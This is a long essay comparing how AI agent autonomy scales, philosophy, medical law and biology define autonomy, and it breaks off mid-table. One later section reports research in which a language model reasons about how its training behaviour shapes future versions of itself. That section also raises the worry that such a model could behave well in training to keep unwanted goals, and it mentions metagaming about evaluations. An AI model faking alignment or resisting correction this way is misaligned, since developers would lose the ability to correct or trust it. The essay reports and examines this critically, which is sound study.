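Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study how people and machines work together, divide autonomy into self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can take care of itself. Engineers usually mean this in relation to a task, such as finding the way around an office, rather than in the sense that a cell maintains itself. Self-directedness is freedom from outside constraints. If an owner marks the kitchen as off limits, a cleaning robot becomes less self-directed but is still just as able to clean kitchens. Conversely, a coding agent may have permission to alter a live database but not enough skill to do it well.

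The distinction helps designers who want to change a machine's autonomy while it is running, a practice known as adjustable autonomy. Designers can change the machine's self-directedness by shifting control between it and a person, but giving the machine more control does not make it more capable of using that control well.

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is always a relation. An agent can be autonomous from other agents or from its environment, in which case a stimulus doesn't simply dictate its response. He divided autonomy from other agents into executive autonomy, over how to carry out a goal, and motivational autonomy, over which goals to have. *Founding Autonomy*, his later work with Rino Falcone, adds a resource and a goal to the relation. An agent that needs a resource to reach a goal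 is autonomous from another agent, with respect to that resource and goal, if it doesn't depend on the other agent for the resource.

A cleaning robot that stores its map on the manufacturer's server depends on the manufacturer, but not on its owner, to find its way around. If an advertisement calls the robot autonomous without saying from whom, the claim may be true with respect to the owner but false with respect to the manufacturer. Specifying every dependence makes the description long. With three parties, four resources and two goals, it has 24 entries, which is more than most buyers want.

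### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang ask what role remains for the user of a software agent. They imagine a user asking an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The designers can make the agent respond in five ways without changing its model, tools or computer.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
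|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research, while the agent offers search terms, summaries and code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences; the user can request changes but may not be able to take over |
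| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report; the user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Because the model and tools stay the same, neither capability nor agency can explain the differences. An agent can also have low agency but high autonomy, for example if it can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision.

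Feng and colleagues want to use these levels to certify agents. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Feng and colleagues recognize that levels can mislead regulators about risk. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money alone, while a level 4 agent needs a user to approve one step. If the approval takes one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

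Their proposed test makes an agent's level depend on its capability after all. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and assigns it level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes. Suppose two agents have identical instructions and permissions but different models. One succeeds on 80% of tasks alone, while the other succeeds on 60% alone and 76% with approvals. At a threshold of 75% they receive levels 5 and 4, but at 55% both receive level 5. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, rather than how far its designers meant it to work without its user.

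Their definition also allows the user to be another AI system. If a chatbot passes a question to a medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The medical agent could be at level 1, waiting for instructions at every step, without any person taking part in the exchange. To find out how much human control remains, one therefore has to ask Castelfranchi's question about who the agent is autonomous from.

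### Autonomy as one entry in a profile

In their 2025 work on governing AI agents, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe an agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, goal complexity is how complicated its aims are, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. *Defining AI Agents* sets out their scales for autonomy and generality. The autonomy scale, which they adapted from a well-known scale for driverless cars, starts with a system that automates one task while a person directly oversees the others. At the middle level, the system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at the top it does everything without oversight. The generality scale runs from mastery of a single game to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

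A regulator can use a profile of this kind to see that an agent works unsupervised but can't do much damage. The two scales partly overlap, however, because both depend on the number of tasks. A chess program that plays all night without supervision could fall at the lowest level of autonomy because it automates a single task, or at the highest because it performs every task it has without oversight.

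The philosopher Leonard Dung's "agency profile" has a different list: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, as Ranisch and Salloch (2026) summarize it in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Autonomy in this profile means only that a system functions without outside intervention, and intentionality means that it can act for reasons. Dung wants to describe artificial agency in particular, so he includes planning and reasons where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include the range of an agent's tasks. The lists also differ in what they count as autonomy. Kant would have put acting for reasons at the centre of autonomy, but Dung lists it separately. Intentionality is the hardest entry to test, because philosophers disagree about whether acting for reasons requires mental states.

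### When nobody holds a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) defines autonomy by who has authority over an agent instead of by how much humans are involved. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization for the agent to act on that person's behalf. It is autonomous only if nobody holds one. A coding agent completing a developer's task is delegated, however long it works unattended. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, even if its designers set its goal.

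An autonomous agent in this sense still has an owner, who is responsible for it and can shut it down. Dias Ferreira separates the power to shut down an agent from the mandate because different parties may hold them. If a company runs an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act and the company can switch the agent off.

By this definition, the agent that writes a whole report at Feng and colleagues' level 5 isn't autonomous at all, because it acts for the user who requested the report. If the user revoked the mandate and the company left the agent running, the agent could become autonomous without any change in its program. A court would want to know about that change because it affects who must answer for what the agent does.

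The definition is closest to the autonomy of the Greek city-state, but a city that a foreign power could abolish at will would hardly have counted as autonomous. Dias Ferreira can reply that the power to stop an agent differs from the right to direct it. That is true, but if the agent responded to threats, its owner could still direct it by threatening to switch it off.

### How far the scales agree

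*Defining AI Agents* also describes scales from two other groups. Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ranks them by how much a person is involved in their actions. At the lowest level, the system only recommends actions. At the second, it acts if a person approves, at the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts without human involvement.

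The ratings below apply each scale's published descriptions to a coding agent that edits and tests software by itself but needs approval before it changes a live website.

| Scale | What it describes | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks the AI does without oversight | 3 of 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 of 5 |
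| OECD | Who must act before an action goes ahead | Low for the website, medium or high for the editing |

All four scales rise as people do less, and the top level of each is for systems that work without people. The middle levels differ more, and even shared terms can mislead. "Consultant" is the AI's role at Morris and colleagues' level 2 but the user's role at Feng and colleagues' level 3.

They also seem to disagree about whether any system has reached the top level. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But in 2025 Feng and colleagues had already placed two systems at level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. They disagree mostly because they define full autonomy differently. A system reaches Feng and colleagues' top level if its design leaves the user no part in the work, even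 if its abilities are unexceptional.

Companies also describe agents differently. OpenAI calls them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that follows its developers' fixed script could fit OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's. The confusion has practical effects. *Defining AI Agents* cites research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

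### Autonomy in a weapon

*Autonomy*, an explainer from the University of Queensland's law school (2020), says that lawyers and diplomats who debate autonomous weapons often talk past one another because they use different concepts of autonomy. It recommends applying the word to particular functions. An aircraft whose autopilot holds its course has autonomy in flight. If it can also plot a route and avoid obstacles, it has autonomy in navigation, but people still have to refuel it. There is no clear point at which the aircraft as a whole becomes autonomous. People could agree to call it autonomous once it performs certain critical functions by itself, as long as they remember that this is shorthand.

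The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this approach to weapons and treats selecting and attacking targets as the critical functions. A gun that soldiers must carry, load and repair is an autonomous weapon if it picks its targets and fires by itself, but an aircraft that crosses an ocean by itself and waits for a person to choose the target is not. This division makes sense for the laws of war, where who decides to use force matters more than who steers. It also separates autonomy from competence. A landmine can detect little more than pressure, but it arguably selects and attacks its victims without human intervention.

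Even for a single function, one can measure autonomy by how often a person intervenes or by how detailed the instructions have to be. A pilot who tells an aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane leaves more decisions to the aircraft than one who enters a long list of coordinates and altitudes, although each intervenes only once. ALFUS measures the two separately, but most scales for software agents combine them.

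### What can be measured, and what one level hides

The easiest quantities to measure are those that an observer can count. *Defining AI Agents* gives a formula for the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to step in. But a rate may be low because the agent is good at its job, because its tasks are easy, or because the supervisor has stopped paying attention. An evaluator can rule out inattention by checking the supervisor's work, and can allow for easy tasks by reporting their difficulty separately, as ALFUS does.

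Permissions are also fairly easy to establish, because an evaluator can read which actions require approval and try to get the agent to take them without approval. Contracts may settle who holds a mandate. Mission complexity and goal complexity are much harder to establish, because adding up subtasks, deadlines and vehicles requires someone to decide how much weight each gets relative to the others.

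A measure that combines autonomy with competence is sometimes useful. A fire service buying a search robot, for example, wants to know whether the robot can find people without help. But a regulator who wants to limit autonomy needs to measure the two separately. Developers can quickly lower an agent's autonomy by adding an approval step, and its score on a scale that mostly measures competence may hardly change.

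Even after we settle the weights for turning a profile into one level, the ranking can also depend on whether we add or multiply the entries. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) combines drones' autonomy levels with the performance of their components, and found that some methods ranked the same drones differently. If one drone scores 9 and 1 and another scores 4 and 4, the first wins when we add (10 to 8) and the second wins when we multiply (16 to 9). The paper adopts a weighted product and applies it to seven drones. This makes the ranking consistent but penalizes a drone heavily for a single weakness. That suits a buyer whose drone will crash if any component fails, but a buyer who can cover the weakness with a human operator would do better to see the separate scores.

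## How philosophy, medicine and law divide the autonomy of persons

Philosophers, doctors and lawyers distinguish different kinds of autonomy in persons, even though someone who doubts that a drone is really autonomous usually has a human being in mind as the clear case. One of these distinctions goes back to Kant and his critics.

### Kant's law and a person's own life

Kant defined autonomy as the will's property of "being a law unto itself". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, nothing external can stand in the way of a free will, but the will still needs a law to guide its decisions, and only the will itself can supply one. That law can't take its content from desires or from anyone's particular circumstances, so it must be universal. Kant therefore held that people should act only on principles they could consistently will as laws for everyone.

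Personal autonomy is a later idea. Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, traces it to nineteenth- and twentieth-century critics of Kant, for whom autonomy meant directing oneself in line with one's individual identity. It can concern any part of life, including parts that raise no moral questions. Suppose a woman leaves a law firm to restore old boats because she loves the work. Most theorists of personal autonomy would consider her decision a good example of it, but for Kant her love of boats can't be what makes the decision autonomous. A burglar who has thought hard about his values and endorses them might also have personal autonomy, though he could hardly will burglary as a law for everyone.

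The two ideas differ in what they count as the self. Kant's lawgiver is the reasoning will, which everyone has regardless of their circumstances, so he thought that autonomy entitles all persons to the same respect. Personal autonomy belongs to an individual with her own history and attachments, who may have a lot of it at work but little when someone offers her a cigarette.

### Four meanings, or eight

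Joel Feinberg, who wrote on the moral limits of criminal law, found that "autonomy" can refer to a capacity for self-government, the actual condition of self-government, an ideal of character, or a right. A man of thirty who could manage his own affairs but lets his mother make every decision has the capacity but is not governing himself. He is even further from the ideal, which is the character of someone who has fully developed the capacity. He still has the right, so he could tell his mother to stop.

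Feinberg thought that the capacity and the condition come in degrees, while the right is absolute within its boundaries. One patient may weigh evidence far better than another, but if both are above a minimum level, they have the same right to refuse an injection. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) suggests that the capacity is the basis of the other three. That would explain why one word covers them all, though a person can have the capacity without the condition.

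The philosopher Nomy Arpaly separates even more. *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'* (2009), a blog post about her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, lists eight senses:

- self-control, or acting on one's own best judgment;
- the ability to take care of oneself;
- independence of mind;
- the moral claim that an attacker or a thief violates;
- authenticity, or acting on what one in fact cares about deeply;
- identification, or feeling undivided about what one does;
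- a "heroic" autonomy that supposedly only exceptional people have;
- responsiveness to reasons.

According to the post, a person can have one of these without another. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck lacks self-control, because he acts against his own judgment, but he responds to good reasons through his compassion. In another example, neuroscientists rewire an academic called Beth to make her as devoted to her work as her colleague Ann. Beth now responds to reasons just as Ann does, but she lacks Ann's independence of mind.

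A commenter objected that Beth isn't responsive to reasons, since she would be just as devoted to modelling if the neuroscientists had chosen that instead. The post's author replied that this describes a Beth with a different character, whereas responsiveness depends on how she would respond to different reasons with the character she has. The reply seems right, and it means that a person can reason well now even though someone else has tampered with their mind.

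Arpaly holds that only responsiveness to reasons is strictly necessary for moral responsibility. In *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, Arpaly discusses David Velleman's example of a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference and ends up shouting at him. The man later feels that his resentment, not he, was speaking. Velleman denies that the outburst was fully autonomous, but most people would still blame the man for it. Velleman can answer that the man is to blame for not watching his resentment. Arpaly points out that this can't cover every case, because people sometimes take every precaution and still lash out, and we sometimes praise an unplanned break with a friend who has behaved badly.

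### Mackenzie and Killmister

The lists so far mostly describe the person herself. Catriona Mackenzie, whose theory Penczek analyses, adds conditions that depend on how other people treat that person.

| Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Self-determination | Enough freedom, including freedom from coercion and manipulation; access to worthwhile opportunities |
| Self-governance | An authentic sense of who one is and what matters; the skills to live by it |
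| Self-authorization | Taking responsibility for one's reasons; attitudes such as self-respect; recognition by others as an autonomous person |

A dissident under house arrest may know what she values and have the skills to live by it, but she has little self-determination. A free and talented woman may lack self-authorization if years of contempt have convinced her that her judgment is worthless.

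Mackenzie denies that the three dimensions develop one more basic idea, but she also denies that they are three concepts. According to Penczek, her reason is that the concept of autonomy plays an important part in many social and moral practices. That is a good reason to keep the word, but it is less clear that it shows there is a single concept, since a word can be useful in several practices because it means something different in each.

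Killmister (2018), in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, also treats autonomy as one concept. She divides it into self-definition, self-realisation, self-unification and self-constitution, but holds that self-governance unites them. She also distinguishes two roles of the self, as a personal identity and as a practical agent. For example, a man might be clear that he is a devoted father and still be bad at making and carrying out plans.

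### A patient who refuses

Suppose a woman has a one-in-five chance of dying within a year unless she has an operation. The operation kills one patient in a hundred. Her brother, who will inherit her house, shows her a forged letter that puts the operation's death rate at one in two. She understands what the surgeon proposes, compares the risks and refuses, because she wants to live.

| Facet | In this patient |
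|---|---|
| Capacity to decide | Present |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Present as an ability, but the letter hides the reason that matters most |
| Authenticity | Her wish to live is her own, but the refusal works against it |
| Freedom from manipulation | Absent |
| Self-authorization | Mostly present, since she stands by her decision and can defend it |
| Right to refuse | Present if capacity is enough for it |

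Whether the refusal is autonomous overall depends on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts theories into four families. The refusal meets the coherence theorists' test because her motive fits her own point of view, whatever its origin. A second group requires that she respond to the reasons that actually exist, and she is not responding to an important one. A third group requires only that she can reason from what she believes and wants. She does this well, though some in this group would add that a refusal is not autonomous if it results from outside interference with her thinking. Incompatibilists think that causes beyond a person's control always undermine autonomy if they fully determine what she does, so for them the brother's lie is just one example of a general problem.

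The encyclopedia also gives an argument for why ignorance might matter. If someone authorizes an action to avoid an outcome, but the action is in fact a way of bringing it about, there is a sense in which she hasn't authorized what she is doing. The patient authorizes a refusal that would improve her chances, but her actual refusal makes them much worse.

This argument would apply equally if she had read a misprint in a hospital leaflet. Her belief, her reasoning and the danger to her would be the same, but nobody would have manipulated her. With the forged letter, another person has steered her decision for his own ends. Arpaly doubts that anyone would deny that an ill-informed decision can be autonomous. Columbus was badly informed when he sailed west, but the decision was his. The patient's refusal is harder to classify because someone deliberately misinformed her.

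### What consent rules test

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for capacity. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Being lied to by her brother is not such an impairment, so the patient passes. She would also pass the test in a psychiatric field guide that Arpaly quotes, under which patients must be able to understand the facts, appreciate how they bear on their own situation, reason to a choice and communicate it.

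Neither test covers whether a patient's motives are authentic or whether she identifies with them. Arpaly notes that unwilling addicts and people torn by inner conflict often pass the psychiatric test. Mackenzie and Rogers (2013), in *Autonomy, vulnerability and capacity*, argue that a mainly cognitive assessment of capacity is too narrow. They want professionals to consider authenticity, consistency over time, accountability to others and attitudes to oneself, and find these conditions implicit in the Act's code of practice.

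There is a good argument for a narrower test. The philosopher Uma Narayan proposes counting a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she wants to limit the state's excuses for interfering in voluntary choices. A doctor who could overrule inauthentic refusals would have to decide which values are really a patient's own, and might too easily conclude that the strange ones aren't. Mackenzie and Rogers themselves ask whether their conditions are too demanding for people whose capacity is already limited. A narrow test seems reasonable for deciding who may refuse treatment, as long as nobody takes passing it as proof of autonomy in every other sense.

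### What autonomy means in law

The Act never mentions autonomy, and the word has no legal definition in England and Wales. *The Relationship Between Autonomy and Adult Mental Capacity* finds that judges there give three accounts of how the two are connected:

1. People with mental capacity are autonomous, and people without it are not.
2. Capacity is necessary but not enough, because the decision must also be free of undue outside influence.
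3. A person can sometimes be autonomous about a matter even without capacity.

The judges don't form camps, and no account has replaced the others. The same judge may switch between accounts to suit the case. The first account relieves the court of responsibility for what happens when someone with capacity makes an unwise choice, and it also supports the court's authority to override the wishes of someone without capacity.

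The patient's refusal stands on the first account but may not on the second, since a forged letter looks like undue influence. The High Court can also use its separate inherent jurisdiction to protect vulnerable adults who have capacity, and has described the aim as letting them "regain their autonomy of decision making". BMJ's *Vulnerable adults can be autonomous* (2020) objects that such adults may already be autonomous, because they can reason soundly from their own values. It also distinguishes removing pressure so that someone can give genuine consent from enabling her to exercise autonomy. The least intrusive remedy for the patient is to show her that the letter is a forgery, which removes the manipulation and leaves the decision to her.

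Dawson (2024), in *A Critical Examination of the Concept of Autonomy in Law*, collects complaints that the term "autonomy" is ambiguous, hard to define or without an accepted meaning in international law. One of his sources, the political scientist Matti Wiberg, thinks that vagueness can be useful. In the Camp David agreement of 1978, Israel agreed to offer autonomy to Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, but the text didn't define the word. According to Wiberg, the Israelis took it to mean limited control of some day-to-day affairs, and the Egyptians took it to mean at least self-government.

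Dawson defends a single definition of autonomy as self-governance, and says that one must always ask "with respect to what". He argues that theorists go wrong when they mistake features of autonomous people, vehicles or states for features of the concept. He also denies that autonomy comes in degrees. In his view, an offender with an electronic tag is more autonomous than a prisoner in maximum security only because the offender governs himself in more respects, such as what he eats.

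This would at least have exposed the disagreement at Camp David, where the two sides differed over whether Palestinians would control matters such as security. It helps less in the patient's case. People can agree that the question is whether she governs herself with respect to this operation and still disagree about the answer, because they disagree about how manipulation affects self-governance.

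### Motives of one's own

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral and political autonomy suggests that Feinberg's four meanings share a more specific core idea, that of a person who can act, reflect and choose on the basis of factors that are somehow her own. The four meanings are being able to live this way, actually doing so, doing so perfectly, and having a right to do so. Other facets of autonomy fit this core less well. Someone who learns to fix her own car depends less on mechanics, whether or not her motives are authentic. And Kant's autonomy fits only if a person's desires don't count as her own, which most theorists of personal autonomy would deny.

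The word "own" means something different when applied to a bacterium. *E. coli* swims towards sugar using receptors and motors that it built itself, so the movement is its own in the biologists' sense. But self-production can't be what makes a person's motive her own. The patient's body made and maintains the neurons that store her belief about the operation, yet the belief came from her brother. She could question the belief and give it up, whereas a bacterium can't question its attraction to sugar.

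Many of a person's goals come from outside them, as a cleaning robot's do. For autonomy, the Routledge Encyclopedia requires only that people be able to assess their values critically. The robot isn't autonomous by this standard, because it can't assess whether cleaning floors is worth doing.

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that extending the word "autonomy" to machines, especially weapons, hides a change of meaning. She takes her standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires the process leading to the action to be moderately responsive to reasons and to be the agent's own, which requires the agent to have taken responsibility for it. Battaglia gives both conditions a social reading. People become autonomous agents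 by demanding reasons from one another, answering for what they do and recognizing one another as moral equals, none of which engineers require when they call a machine autonomous.

This is a good reason not to infer accountability from independent operation. Battaglia's argument is weaker when she also claims that machines can't have this kind of autonomy however advanced they become. A language model can already give reasons when asked and change its answer in response to an objection. Battaglia would call this simulation, because the model doesn't recognize anyone as a moral equal. She may be right, but a definition of autonomy can't establish that, because it is a claim about how such systems work.

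## A bacterium, a cleaning robot and a software agent compared

*E. coli*, a household cleaning robot and a coding agent each have a different set of results on the seven tests. The entries below assume ordinary conditions, in which the bacterium lives in a gut, the robot cleans a flat, and the agent has permission to edit a company's files and run programs.

| Facet | *E. coli* | Cleaning robot | Coding agent |
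|---|---|---|---|
| Operating without direction | Yes | Yes, until it gets stuck | Yes, on many tasks |
| Obtaining energy and resources | Yes | Finds the charger, but others supply the electricity | No |
| Self-production | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive regulation | Yes | In part | Doubtful |
| Originating goals | In a weak sense | No | Doubtful |
| Governing oneself by reasons | No | No | In part |
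| Freedom from another's authority | Does not apply | No | No |

*E. coli* produces itself but can't consider a reason. The coding agent changes its plan when a test fails, although it doesn't produce itself. If both entries are right, a system can have either of these facets without the other. But several entries are open to dispute.

### Swimming to sugar and driving to a charger

Chemotaxis and docking each take a system towards a source of energy, but only the bacterium also uses what it finds to build its own parts. *E. coli* takes in sugar through its membrane and breaks it down. Some of the energy turns its flagella, the rotating filaments it swims with, and some of the carbon goes into new flagella, receptors and membrane. Swimming therefore helps the bacterium make the parts it needs to swim. The robot uses electricity from a power station to turn its wheels, but a factory makes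 its parts.

The bacterium and the robot are most alike in how they obtain energy. Sugar reaches the gut because the host ate something, much as electricity reaches the charger because someone plugged it in. A strict reader could therefore lower the bacterium's entry to "in part". The bacterium still does more than the robot, because it has to extract usable energy from the sugar through its own chemistry.

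Adaptive regulation is harder to judge. When amino acids run short, *E. coli* slows its production of ribosomes before the shortage becomes fatal. The robot docks before its battery is empty, but an empty battery isn't a viability limit, because the robot will work again once someone charges it. A fall down the stairs, however, could destroy it, and many cleaning robots have sensors that detect an edge and stop them from driving over it. These robots do respond to a real danger in advance, but only to dangers that a designer foresaw, and not to a bearing that is slowly wearing out.

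The bacterium easily passes the test for originating goals, because nobody designed it and so no designer set any goal it has. Whether it has goals at all depends on the definition. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* uses "goal" in the cybernetic sense of a preferred state that a system steers towards. In this sense, a bacterium's goals extend to the sugar concentration nearby, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century. In the philosophers' sense of ends that one has chosen, the bacterium has no goals.

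Asking whether anyone may overrule *E. coli* has no useful yes-or-no answer, because the bacterium makes no decisions of the kind that anyone could have a right to overrule. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic, for example, isn't violating its independence.

### How long a software agent can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every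 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a different set of tasks and gave the longest horizon as 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

A model's horizon indicates how big a job someone could usefully hand over to it, if a 50% success rate is good enough. A horizon of a working week doesn't mean that the model runs for a week. The horizon also doesn't directly measure autonomy, since an agent that works alone all night and produces rubbish has been just as free from direction as one that succeeds.

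The exact number is also uncertain. Faisal notes that most human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

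The kind of work matters as well as its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none useful. Faisal reports, however, that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

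*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal puts the companies' horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. So the same agent might finish a long programming exercise alone but need its user within a quarter of an hour on a messier job. The entry therefore can't be much more precise than "Yes, on many tasks" without naming the task.

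### Three conditions applied to ChatGPT

A long horizon would not make a language model an agent on the biological account. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that ChatGPT fails two of that account's three conditions, individuality and normativity, and partly fails the third, interactional asymmetry.

ChatGPT does not meet the criterion of individuality because people and machines outside it keep it in existence. It is also hard to say which part of it would be the individual. The text it processes changes with every word, the trained network transforms that text but stays the same itself, and the hardware would work just as well if it were processing something else.

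The software agent fails the normativity criterion because it doesn't have to do anything to avoid breaking down, and because its training measured success by an external error function. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in how it handles mistakes. A model can often find an error in its earlier output when asked, but not otherwise. This symptom has become less reliable because developers now build self-checking into many models, as Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge, and a coding agent will usually look for the cause of a failed test without being asked. Their point about where the norm comes from still holds, since people chose both the training and the task.

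Such corrections are also why the agent is marked "in part" under governing oneself by reasons. It treats an error message as a reason to abandon its fix, but it doesn't respond to reasons consistently. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from letting that knowledge constrain the action. It finds some evidence in recent incidents that a model can have the knowledge and still not act on it.

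A bare language model does less badly on asymmetry. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare its operation to something rolling downhill. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly shapes what it does next.

The three verdicts follow from Barandiaran and Almendros's biological account but don't show that it is right, so someone who rejects the account can reject the verdicts. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that language models comfortably count as agents if one takes the mind to be a system that draws inferences from representations of the world. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls such systems "agency without intelligence".

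### Memory, tools and long runs

A coding agent has more than a bare model does, and the additions might change the verdicts.

If the agent keeps a notes file, its next step depends partly on what it wrote earlier. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some agency through notes and photographs. With this kind of memory, the objection that the system has no internal state no longer holds, at least for the agent as a whole, which strengthens the case for asymmetry.

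Notes do less to make a software agent an individual, because they don't produce the network that reads them. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a self-sustaining network of habits can be an individual, and an agent whose notes include an instruction to keep rereading and rewriting them has something like a habit. But unlike a habit, which disappears without practice, a file stays on its disk even if nothing reads it.

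Tools let the agent change the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. It can install a program, connect to another computer or schedule its own next run. This is close to what asymmetry requires. Tools don't supply a norm, however, since the agent uses them for whatever goal it already has.

Longer runs have a similar effect, because the agent's own text comes to outweigh the user's opening request and more of what the agent does depends on what it did before. But running for a long time doesn't make a system an individual in the relevant sense, since a refrigerator runs for years without becoming one. A longer job also gives the agent more chances to fail, but if it does, the user loses the work and the network is unchanged.

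These additions therefore change only the verdict on asymmetry. They matter more to whether language models can at least operate as if they were agents, which Barandiaran and Almendros left open. At the time, models scored far below people on tests of this, but METR's figures largely settle the question for work with checkable results.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model that protected its own goals would be a better challenge to the verdict on normativity. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe behavior somewhat like this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models, though they didn't try to elicit this and the test environments didn't mention training. Sometimes it reasons that training could reinforce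 a bad action and make similar actions more likely later.

According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes adjust their behavior based on how it will affect future checkpoints (later saved versions of the model), and in some cases describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use similar reasoning to keep goals its developers never wanted. It could behave well during training so that training did not change those goals, then pursue them afterwards.

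These reports show that a model can describe its own dispositions, predict that training might change them, and treat this as relevant to what it should do. A system that keeps its goals by planning would need all three abilities. The reports are weaker evidence that any model keeps its goals this way. GLM-5.3 reasoned like this occasionally, in behavioural tests, which can't show whether a goal survived training because of that reasoning.

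Keeping a goal is also different from originating one. GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning. OpenAI, which has observed elaborate metagaming in its own models, uses the term for reasoning about questions such as whether the model is being evaluated and what behaviour the evaluation rewards. If the guess is right, the model's concern for its successors is a by-product of training for high scores, which seems a poor basis for autonomy. But a bacterium's attraction to sugar is a product of natural selection, and biologists don't treat that as a reason to deny it autonomy.

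None of this is self-production. A bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, whereas a trained network stays unchanged in storage until someone alters it. Training changes the network but is not part of its upkeep. The model's answers influence those changes, but the developers' software and computers calculate them and carry them out. A model that successfully protected its goals would have prevented an alteration without making any of its own parts.

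One could reply that the system is the model's character, not its network. Retraining could then end the system while leaving a working network, and by reasoning about training the model would be responding to a threat before it arrived. This is the best argument for crediting the agent with adaptive regulation, and it is why the entry is "doubtful" rather than "no". But regulation has to work fairly reliably, and so far the evidence shows only that the model sometimes considers the threat.

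### Two ways to add up a profile

The facets can still be combined into a single score by weighting them. The facet scores below are only illustrative and run from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They leave out freedom from authority, which doesn't apply to the bacterium. The maintenance weights might suit a biologist, and the deliberation weights might suit someone who wants to know which system is worth reasoning with.

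| Facet | *E. coli* | Robot | Agent | Maintenance weight | Deliberation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating without direction | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Obtaining energy and resources | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Adaptive regulation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
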